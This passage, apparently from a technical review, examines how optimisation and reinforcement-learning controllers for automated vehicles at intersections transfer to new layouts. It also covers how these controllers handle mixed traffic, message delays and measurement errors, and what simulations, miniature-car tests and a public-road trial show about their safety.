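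Lifshits and colleagues got 100 clean runs in their test, which gives a limit of 3%, but what that limit covers depends heavily on where the runs come from. They drew the runs at random from the same 72 traffic situations they had used for training (18 basic situations in four orientations each). Every vehicle starts at 20 metres per second, and the policy makes no random choices during the test. If nothing else varies, repeating a situation gives the same result and no new information.

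A hundred random draws from 72 situations include about 54 different ones on average. Since the policy failed in none of the draws, it is unlikely to fail in more than two of the 72, which agrees with the 3% limit. Running each situation once would have shown exactly how many it fails in. Neither test would show how often the policy fails when vehicles start at other speeds or distances.

The limit also does not apply when the number of controlled vehicles changes. When Lifshits and colleagues used a policy trained with three controlled vehicles to control five, it failed in 6% of runs, twice the limit from the original test.

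## Transfer to other street layouts

The policy of Lifshits and colleagues failed more often when two controlled vehicles were added on the same road, and a new street layout is a bigger change. Mirzaei and Givargis say an advantage of their learned method is that it "can be extended to arbitrary street layouts", while their optimisation program needs a perfect rectangular grid. They did not test the learned method on other layouts, as both of their examples are grids.

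### What the 2017 claim covers

The trained network cannot transfer to another street layout. Its only inputs are the vehicles' coordinates and speeds, so its weights hold everything it has learned about the streets and destinations. Suppose it has learned to accelerate east from the point (0.5, 0.5), where a street begins. In a town with a building just east of that point, it would give the same command and send the vehicle into the wall. The number of vehicles is also fixed, since a network for six vehicles has 24 inputs and 12 outputs, with none for a seventh. A new layout, an extra vehicle or a new set of destinations therefore requires new training.

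The training method extends to other layouts. The designer changes the part of the simulator that detects street edges, then trains another network. The reward may need changing too, because it uses the straight-line distance to the destination. On a grid, a vehicle on a shortest route always moves closer to its destination. In a town with dead ends or a river, the vehicle may first have to drive away from its destination, which increases the penalty. The agent could then learn to wait at the end of a nearby cul-de-sac. Measuring distance along the streets would avoid this. Mirzaei and Givargis suggest using pre-trained networks to shorten training, but leave this to future work.

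An optimisation program with fixed paths needs only a list of routes and the conflict areas where they cross, not a grid. Gun and colleagues used theirs on both square grids and the road network of a real mine. Software can produce the list from a digital map. For Dublin, Shi finds every point where two paths through a junction cross, then merges points within about 2 metres of each other into one conflict area. One junction with 11 incoming lanes has nine such areas. Shi uses them for a learned scheduler, but a MILP could use the same list.

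A path-based program needs new data for a new layout, but no training. It may take longer to solve if the layout has more crossing paths, because these add binary variables.

### Observations relative to the vehicle

A policy can serve several layouts if its inputs do not depend on the map's coordinates. Xu, Hu and Alrifaee (2024), in *SigmaRL*, designed such inputs for a policy that controls each vehicle's speed and steering. All vehicles use the same policy, and each one receives 32 numbers, measured from its own position and heading:

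- its speed, its distance from the centre of its lane, and its distances from the left and right lane boundaries (4 numbers)
- three points on its route just ahead (6 numbers)
- the corners, velocity and distance of each of two nearby vehicles (22 numbers)

A right turn produces much the same inputs in any town. The policy receives three points on the route as input, so a new destination needs no retraining. Each vehicle runs its own copy of the policy network, so adding vehicles does not change it.

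They trained the policy at one intersection with four vehicles, which took less than an hour on a single processor. They then tested it without further training on three new layouts, with six vehicles at another intersection and eight each on a motorway on-ramp and a roundabout. For comparison, they trained versions that each lacked one feature of the design. The table gives the share of time steps with a collision and the average speed of the simulated vehicles, which are 16 centimetres long and have a top speed of 0.8 metres per second:

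| Inputs | New intersection | On-ramp | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.96%, 0.71 m/s | 0.09%, 0.69 m/s | 0.33%, 0.67 m/s |
| Bird's-eye view instead of the vehicle's own view | 0.22%, 0.07 m/s | 0.03%, 0.06 m/s | 1.30%, 0.07 m/s |
| No distances to other vehicles | 4.16%, 0.72 m/s | 3.56%, 0.71 m/s | 5.15%, 0.70 m/s |

With a bird's-eye view, the vehicles hardly moved. They had fewer collisions at the new intersection than with the full design, so this version would have looked better if judged only by its collision rate. Including the distances to other vehicles reduced collisions by a factor of 4 to 40. A network could calculate these distances from the corners, so including them probably helps by making them easier to use.

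With the full design, the vehicles could drive on other layouts, but not safely. Each simulation lasted one minute, or 1,200 steps, so a collision rate of 0.96% means about 12 steps with a collision per minute among only six vehicles. In about nine out of ten of those steps, a vehicle hit a lane boundary rather than another vehicle.

The tests include no separate result for the training intersection, so they do not isolate how much the new layouts reduced performance. The closest comparison is a larger map that contains the training intersection, where 15 vehicles averaged 0.74 metres per second and had collisions in 0.38% of steps. Speeds on the new layouts were 4% to 9% lower than on this map, and collision rates ranged from a quarter of the map's rate to two and a half times as high.

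### Different numbers of vehicles

A central network can also handle different numbers of vehicles, up to a maximum. Lifshits and colleagues gave theirs inputs for five vehicles and filled the unused ones with zeros, which is how a policy trained with three controlled vehicles could control five. However, their 72 traffic situations all take place at one intersection, rotated into four orientations, so they cover only one layout. The rotations make a difference only because the inputs are map coordinates. If the inputs were measured from each vehicle, all four orientations would produce identical inputs.

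A graph network treats each vehicle as a node and connects vehicles that may affect each other. It has no fixed limit on the number of vehicles because it applies the same calculation to every connection and combines the results, for example by adding them up.

*Hierarchical GNN-Based Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Queue-Jump Lane and Emergency Vehicle Corridor* (2026) trained a graph-based policy with 6 to 18 vehicles on a stretch of road where vehicles make way for an ambulance or fire engine, then tested it with 20 to 25. Travel time rose by 18%, from 15.8 to 18.7 seconds, compared with 41% for MAAC, another multi-agent algorithm.

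The advantage was smaller on a longer road. When the length increased from 200 to 300 metres, travel time rose by 54% with the graph network and 62% with MAAC, mostly because of the extra distance. The paper's own scores for retained performance, 87.2% and 69.8%, suggest a much larger difference. These comparisons cover travel time but not collisions, and the road has no intersection.

### Collisions on unfamiliar maps

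The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues measured both safety and efficiency on unfamiliar maps. For each of three safety rewards, they trained five policies on a roundabout and five on an intersection, then tested all ten on both maps without a safety filter. Each map was familiar to half of the policies and new to the other half, so a difference in difficulty between the maps cannot explain the averages:

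| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, new map | Vehicles reaching their exit per second, training map | Vehicles reaching their exit per second, new map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| One-step CBF | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Look-ahead CBF | 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.91 |

On the new map, 13% to 22% fewer vehicles got through. Collisions rose by about half with the time-to-collision reward, more than doubled with the one-step CBF reward, and rose almost twelvefold with the look-ahead reward. The policies trained with the look-ahead reward were still the safest there, but a developer who had tested them only on the training map would have badly underestimated their collision rate.

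A safety filter can avoid this problem because it does not have to learn anything. The look-ahead filter needs only the vehicles' current states, their routes and the lane boundaries on a digital map, so its proof applies to a new layout as long as the map is correct and the other assumptions hold. It prevented all collisions in 60 simulations, half of them on maps not used to train the policies. A policy poorly suited to the new layout can still cause delays.

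Further training can recover some of that efficiency, and the filter allows training on the new map without crashes. Xu and colleagues used the filter to train each of their ten unsafe policies further on both maps, for half as many time steps as before. Policies given the same extra training without the filter, using the time-to-collision reward, had 2.29 collisions per kilometre during that training.

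Policies given extra training with the filter were later tested without it, and 1.02 vehicles per second reached their exits, up from 0.86 before that training. Collisions fell mostly in the first 40 of 100 training rounds. These results are averages over familiar and new maps.

### Learned speeds with a conventional controller

How well a policy transfers also depends on which decisions it makes. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2026) took controllers for a single vehicle at an intersection and tested them, without retraining, on merging onto a motorway. One was a PPO policy that controlled the vehicle directly. Another used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short trajectory and carries out its first step. In the third, a learned policy chose a target speed and MPC did the driving. The table shows how often each succeeded in dense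 traffic, over 1,000 runs:

| Controller | Intersection | Motorway merge |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 53.3% | 0% |
| MPC alone | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Learned speed with MPC | 67.3% | 83.3% |

The PPO policy left the road within the first few steps of every merging run. MPC stayed on the road because its model of the vehicle still applied and it had a new path to follow. Adding the learned speeds to MPC raised the success rate by 4.5 percentage points at the intersection but lowered it by the same amount in the merge, where the collision rate rose from 12.2% to 16.7%. In lighter traffic, MPC completed every merge with or without the learned speeds.

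The learned part was therefore useful only on the layout where it had trained, but the conventional controller limited the drop in performance elsewhere. The study counted successes, collisions, departures from the road and timeouts, but did not compare travel times. The surrounding vehicles did not try to avoid collisions, so the study's collision rates would not apply to cooperating vehicles.

### Training on many intersections

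A designer can also train a policy on many layouts. Tests on one or two new maps are weak evidence of how a policy would perform across a city. For example, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025) reports excellent generalisation for a three-vehicle policy, but the evidence is a single transfer from a town map in a driving simulator to a map of one real intersection.

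*IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader test built from 16,334 real intersections in ten US cities, with their lane lengths, gradients and speed limits. Unlike AIM, it keeps the traffic lights. Automated vehicles, which made up a third of the traffic in the experiments, adjust their acceleration to reduce the emissions of all vehicles. If a policy lets fewer vehicles through an intersection than simulated human drivers do, its emission savings there count as zero.

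Jayawardana and colleagues trained four kinds of policy on 282 intersections in Salt Lake City, and separately on 621 in Atlanta. Even in the city where they had trained, all four failed at many intersection approaches, with higher emissions or lower throughput than human drivers. A graph network did worse than ordinary PPO, so a flexible network structure did not solve the problem. PPO and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient also performed poorly when moved from Salt Lake City to Atlanta without retraining. In another test, on intersections that combined familiar features in new ways, human drivers did better in almost every case.

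The failures within a single city suggest that the policies struggled to fit several hundred layouts at once, even without having to transfer to new ones. Human drivers and traffic lights probably added to the difficulty, so policies might do better if every vehicle were automated. The benchmark provides no evidence about collisions, because fixed rules keep the vehicles safe and the results cover only emissions and throughput.

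A policy that chooses the crossing order may transfer more easily than one that drives the vehicles, because it does not need information about the shape of the road. Hoysal G and Tallapragada's learned order kept its advantage in unfamiliar traffic patterns, but all the tests used the same intersection. Shi used one policy for a whole city, representing each intersection as a table with up to eight groups of vehicles as rows and up to eight conflict areas as columns. Each cell contains the times at which a group enters and leaves an area. If two groups' times overlap in the same column, the policy delays one of them by 0.1 to 1 second at a time until no overlaps remain. The format fits 1,560 of Dublin's 1,645 intersections, or about 95%.

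Shi simulated two hours of morning traffic in Dublin with only automated vehicles. An upper layer chose how many vehicles to group together:

| Control | Average travel time | Vehicles completing their trips |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 236.3 s | 42,254 |
| One shared policy | 225.3 s | 47,727 |
| Shared policy with extra training for 200 busy intersections | 223.8 s | 48,025 |

The shared policy saved 11 seconds per trip compared with traffic lights, and the extra training saved only another 1.5 seconds. Throughput rose by 13% with the shared policy. The thesis's conclusion gives a throughput gain of 125%, but its figures show a gain of 26% over traffic lights when only 30% of vehicles are automated.

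Shi says the shared policy works without training on the specific intersections. But the training tables came from the combined range of junction types in an urban area, so the result is stronger evidence that one policy can serve many layouts than that it can handle an entirely new one. Shi expects worse performance on highly irregular junctions unlike those in training. The citywide comparison measured travel time, waiting and throughput, but not collisions.

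## Unconnected road users, late messages and physical tests

Shi's Dublin simulation, like most tests so far, contained only automated vehicles that carried out every command. On a real street, some vehicles have no radio link, measured positions contain errors and commands arrive late. An optimised plan can then become unsafe because it has no safety margin, and a learned policy may face situations that did not occur in training.

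### Plans without slack

An optimiser that minimises travel time leaves no more space between vehicles than its constraints require, because extra space would increase travel time. Suppose a controller tells a car travelling at 10 metres per second to brake at 4 metres per second squared for one second, so that it reaches a conflict area just as another car leaves. If the command arrives 0.1 seconds late, the car still slows to 6 metres per second but ends up 0.4 metres ahead of its planned position. It then enters the conflict area 0.07 seconds early, while the other car is still inside. A one-metre error in the car's measured position would shift its arrival by 0.17 seconds.

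Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, measured how tight such plans are. They simulated 480 traffic situations at a T-junction without signals, using two planners that can change who goes first. One searches for the most efficient set of priorities, and the other is a graph network trained with TD3. The table shows how often the smallest gap between one vehicle leaving a conflict area and the next entering it was under a second:

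| Planner | All vehicles automated | Half the vehicles automated |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 35.1% | 26.7% |
| Learned policy | 7.3% | 19.6% |
| Ordinary priority rules | 3.8% | 18.5% |

The optimiser produced so many narrow gaps because it treats a gap of zero seconds as safe. This is also part of the reason it saved slightly more time than the learned policy. Klimke and colleagues plan to increase the gap. Their optimiser is not a mixed-integer program, but one with the same zero-second rule would also produce narrow gaps.

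The remedy is a wider margin, which reduces capacity. If each vehicle occupies a conflict area for one second, up to 3,600 vehicles can pass through it in an hour. Adding 0.2 seconds to each crossing lowers this to 3,000. *Latency-Robust Control of High-Speed Signal-Free Intersections* (2020) studies how delay affects capacity and presents an algorithm that keeps vehicles safe despite delays if they start in a safe state. Hoysal G and Tallapragada's robot trial also needed a margin, to allow for position errors.

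### Late and lost messages

The margin has to cover the whole delay between measuring a vehicle's state and acting on it, which can be much longer than the radio delay. In tests at a real intersection, *Cooperative Intersection Crossing over 5G* (2019) measured an average delay of 70 milliseconds at the level of the control software. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. A safety proof needs an upper limit on the delay, not just an average.

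A controller can compensate for a known delay by predicting where the vehicles will be when its commands arrive. *The Optimal Control Algorithm of Connected and Automated Vehicles at Roundabouts* (2025) includes the delay in its model of vehicle motion for this purpose.

Prediction does not help if a message never arrives. The safest rule is that a vehicle may not enter without permission, as in Dresner and Stone's reservation system. In *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2017), vehicles agree on priority by exchanging messages in rounds. Lost messages can add rounds, but if a round takes 100 milliseconds and a crossing takes 3 seconds, two more make little difference. A controller that continuously sends accelerations needs a different default, such as a backup plan that ends in a stop.

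### Situations outside the training data

A mixed-integer program can plan from any starting state, including one with a broken-down car in the intersection, as long as the controller has data about the car. A learned policy also produces a command in that state, but there is little reason to trust the command if nothing similar happened in training. In the simulator that Mirzaei and Givargis used, every vehicle followed the policy's commands within its physical limits, and the network received exact positions.

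Even a mild mismatch between training and test conditions can affect performance. In mixed traffic, the learned planner of Klimke and colleagues was clearly worse than their optimiser at avoiding stops on the side road. They think the most likely reason is that they trained the planner in continuous traffic, while each test contained only a few vehicles and no new arrivals.

Designers can include some of these problems in training. *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) accounts for uncertainty about human drivers' intentions and tests its policy with measurement noise based on real data. As the share of automated vehicles grew, the policy increased throughput and reduced delay compared with an improved first-in-first-out rule. Human drivers benefited almost as much as automated vehicles.

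### Supervisors that override drivers

The supervisor for which Ahn and Del Vecchio wrote their scheduling program is a central controller that lets people drive until a collision would otherwise become unavoidable. It does the following every 100 milliseconds:

1. It reads each vehicle's position and speed and what its driver is doing with the accelerator and brake.
2. It predicts the vehicles' states at the next step if the drivers continue in the same way.
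3. It checks whether some combination of accelerations from those states would avoid all later collisions, by solving an equivalent job-shop problem.
4. If one exists, it leaves the drivers in control. If not, it overrides them with inputs that keep a safe continuation available.

If the vehicles start in a state with a safe continuation, the supervisor will always have a safe input to apply. This is recursive feasibility again, but the check in step 3 is more demanding than ordinary planning. A controller that drives the vehicles itself needs to find only one safe plan, whereas the supervisor must establish that none exists to justify intervening. If it misses a safe plan, it overrides drivers unnecessarily. Ahn and Del Vecchio suggest that the supervisor could also guard fully automated vehicles, so a learned policy could replace the drivers.

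### Uncontrolled vehicles and measurement errors

The original supervisor controls every vehicle and knows its exact state. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (Ahn, Rizzi and colleagues, 2016) removes both assumptions. Its supervisor works with a range of possible positions and speeds for each vehicle. A controlled vehicle's time slot starts when the vehicle could first be inside the intersection and ends when it must have left.

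The supervisor can measure an uncontrolled vehicle's position and speed but cannot command it. The supervisor therefore blocks the intersection from the earliest time the vehicle could enter to the latest time it could leave, and schedules controlled vehicles around this interval.

The length of the interval depends heavily on what the driver might do. Suppose an uncontrolled car travelling at 10 metres per second is 50 metres from a 5-metre-long intersection. Ahn and colleagues allow position errors of up to 3 metres in their simulations, and assume that uncontrolled drivers accelerate or brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. If we ignore smaller errors and air resistance, the car could enter after 4.2 seconds at the earliest and leave after 7.0 seconds at the latest. The supervisor therefore has to block the intersection for 2.8 seconds, although the car needs only half a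 second to cross at its current speed.

Real drivers can brake much harder than that. If the limit were 2.5 metres per second squared, the simulation's limit for controlled vehicles, the blocked interval would run from 3.6 to 31 seconds. The interval has an end only because the model assumes that cars never travel slower than 1.39 metres per second. New measurements shorten the interval as the car approaches, but the designer still has to choose between narrow limits that a driver may exceed and wide limits that delay traffic.

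The exact version of the supervisor may have to try every crossing order. It took at most 0.067 seconds per step with four controlled and two uncontrolled cars, but with twelve controlled cars there are 479 million orders, and it could not finish within the 0.1-second step. A faster version finds an order by assuming the longest crossing time for every controlled vehicle. It took at most 0.033 seconds with twelve controlled cars. It may intervene when the exact version would not, but it never classifies an unsafe state as safe.

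Both versions treat the whole intersection as one conflict area, so two cars turning right from different roads cannot cross at the same time. They also require known routes and do not prevent rear-end collisions.

Ahn and colleagues tested the exact supervisor with three radio-controlled cars, one of them driven by a person whom the supervisor could not override. In 509 recorded trajectories, two cars were never in the intersection together. In 15 of them, the supervisor found no safe input and the cars had to stop. This happened because measurement errors and other disturbances sometimes exceeded the assumed limits, within which the supervisor's guarantee holds. Ahn and colleagues had left rare large errors out of these limits because, in a small laboratory, the supervisor might otherwise have had no safe state to start from.

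### Traffic lights for human drivers

Le and Malikopoulos keep traffic lights to control human drivers. Their MIQP jointly optimises the lights and the automated vehicles' accelerations. If a human-driven vehicle conflicts with any vehicle on a crossing lane, the two lanes cannot both have a green light. If all the conflicting vehicles are automated, both lanes can have a green light, and the separation constraints determine which vehicle goes first.

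The program predicts that each human driver will keep the same acceleration, within the speed limits, for the next 10 seconds. This prediction is poor over that long a period, so the controller replans every half-second. If a driver starts braking at 4 metres per second squared just after the controller makes a plan, the prediction is only half a metre off when the next plan begins.

This is not enough to guarantee safety. At 15 metres per second, the program requires 21 metres between the positions of two vehicles in the same lane. Suppose the driver in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the automated vehicle behind reacts half a second later and brakes at the program's limit of 4, it needs 35.6 metres to stop but has only 35.1, even before allowing for the length of the car in front. A real car could brake harder than that, but the plan does not ensure that it will have enough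 room. Le and Malikopoulos warn that finding no constraint violations in their solved test problems is not a formal guarantee for the running system.

They simulated 30 minutes of traffic at 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 vehicles per hour. With 20% or 40% automated vehicles, travel times differed little from those with human drivers only. Travel times fell markedly at 60% and above, and the benefits were greatest when every vehicle was automated.

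The traffic-light rule helps explain this pattern. If there is one vehicle on each of two crossing lanes, both are automated 4% of the time when 20% of vehicles are automated, 36% of the time at 60%, and 64% of the time at 80%. With more vehicles on each lane, the chance that all are automated is even lower. Most of the benefit of coordination therefore comes late in the transition to automated traffic.

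With 30 agents (vehicles and traffic-light controllers), Gurobi's computation took 0.53 seconds on average, slightly longer than the half-second between plans. Le and Malikopoulos' approximate method took 0.27 seconds. With 15 agents, Gurobi was faster than the approximate method, taking 0.04 seconds compared with 0.06.

### Collision rates with learned control in mixed traffic

*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) simulated a network of 14 intersections shared by automated vehicles and human drivers. Some intersections had fixed-time traffic lights. At the others, each automated vehicle within 30 metres used a deep Q-network to choose between "stop" and "go", based on each lane's queue and delay and whether the conflict area was occupied.

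The table shows the percentage of vehicles that had at least one collision, with 7,897 vehicles in the network:

| Automated share | 12 of 14 without lights | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.48 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 6.89 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 3.39 | 4.43 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 1.27 | 2.48 | 3.92 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 2.82 |

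Collisions generally became rarer as the share of automated vehicles grew and as the policy replaced more traffic lights. The collision rate, averaged over the four shares of automated vehicles, was 2.52% when the policy controlled four intersections and 0.93% when it controlled 12.

Fan also tested whether the number of vehicles and left turns contributed to collisions. Reducing the number of vehicles by a quarter, to 5,911, lowered the average collision rate across all configurations from 1.51% to 1.13%, although the rate rose in 7 of the 20 cases. Replacing left turns with straight-ahead trips lowered the average to 1.25%, but it increased collisions at every share of automated vehicles in the configuration where the policy controlled ten intersections. These tests show which conditions are associated with more collisions, but not how individual collisions happened or which driver was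 at fault.

Even at the lowest rate in the table, 0.59%, about 47 vehicles collided in a simulation of less than 17 minutes. Real traffic with human drivers and traffic lights is far safer, so the study is more useful for comparing configurations than for predicting crashes. It also gives a single rate for each case without a measure of spread, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

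The policy has only a penalty to discourage collisions, and the penalty's formula contains an error. Fan defines the safety term as −1 for a collision and then multiplies it by a negative weight, which would reward collisions. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but anyone reproducing the study would have to correct it.

### Tests with miniature cars

Physical tests include problems that many simulations leave out, such as detecting vehicles and sending messages. In *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Bae, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a 1:15-scale four-way intersection. A laser scanner on a one-metre pole detects the cars, and a computer next to it sends each automated car a speed ten times per second.

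The coordination method uses fixed rules instead of optimisation or learning. Automated cars have priority in order of arrival, and those with lower priority slow down until their predicted paths are clear. A human-driven car always goes first. If it could go straight or turn left, the controller keeps both paths clear until the car's position shows which one it is taking.

In a test with four automated cars and one human-driven car, the computation for a full cycle took 31.79 milliseconds on average and 40.39 at most. Object detection accounted for 99.3% of the average, and coordination took 0.15 milliseconds. A controller that replaced the coordination rules with a mixed-integer program would have about 60 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond cycle left for the solver.

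The scanner also sometimes missed cars that were partly hidden and, when cars were close together, reported extra ones that were not there. In one case it missed an automated car, but this did no harm because the car was also sending its own position. Missing a human-driven car would be more dangerous, since it sends nothing. The software also discards detections that are not close to a human-driven car's last known position, so it might reject the car when the scanner detects it again.

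A motion-capture system supplied the automated cars' positions. Bae and colleagues plan to add positioning with the cars' own sensors, and to simulate message delays and losses.

*A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with four 1:10-scale cars that find their own positions with laser scanners and motion sensors. The cars drove around a figure-eight track at up to one metre per second and negotiated each crossing by radio with a central controller. Each car proposes a trajectory, and the controller either accepts it or replies with later times. Cars negotiate in order of arrival, so the scheme is a reservation system.

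A car has to finish negotiating within a two-metre stretch of track. If messages take too long, the system switches to a backup mode. Vehicles are supposed to follow ordinary right-of-way rules in this mode, but in the current version all the cars stop. The test ended when the batteries ran out, after more than an hour without a collision. The cars were slow and repeated the same four routes, so the test is better evidence that the parts work together than that the system would be safe in varied traffic.

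### Full-size trials and public roads

Full-size tests have been much smaller. Farina and colleagues say these tests typically involve two or three vehicles and a single crossing under controlled conditions. They cite trials of a distributed protocol by Di Vaio and colleagues (2019) and of distributed model predictive control by Katriniok and colleagues (2022). Ahn and colleagues mention 2013 field tests of an earlier supervisor for two vehicles.

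As of late 2026, neither mixed-integer optimisation nor reinforcement learning appears to have run a public intersection permanently. The closest case is a trial by Klimke and colleagues at a T-junction in Ulm-Lehr, Germany, that they had already simulated. They drove three prototype automated vehicles with safety drivers through ordinary public traffic, and believe they were the first to test such planners in these conditions. Cameras, radar and laser scanners at the junction detected other vehicles, and a nearby server sent plans over a 5G network with a delay of about 15 milliseconds.

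There were 12 runs with the optimiser, 20 with the learned policy and 5 under the normal priority rules. In a typical cooperative manoeuvre, the vehicle on the main road gave up its right of way so that the other two could turn at the same time. Both planners significantly shortened the crossing times of the two turning vehicles.

Neither planner fully controlled the junction. Human drivers followed the usual priority rules, and the optimiser considered only manoeuvres that would work whatever those drivers did. The server gave each automated vehicle a time window for crossing, but the vehicle planned its own motion and checked that the window was safe. The planners did not account for pedestrians and other road users who do not keep to lanes.

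The trial shows that both kinds of planner can work with real vehicles and radio links, but 32 coordinated runs are far too few to establish a crash rate. Even if none of them had a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would be about 9% per run, by the rule of three.

*Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025) extends the optimising planner to other kinds of crossings and merges, and adds a faster heuristic for heavy traffic. Its 13 test scenarios are based on real places but run in simulation.
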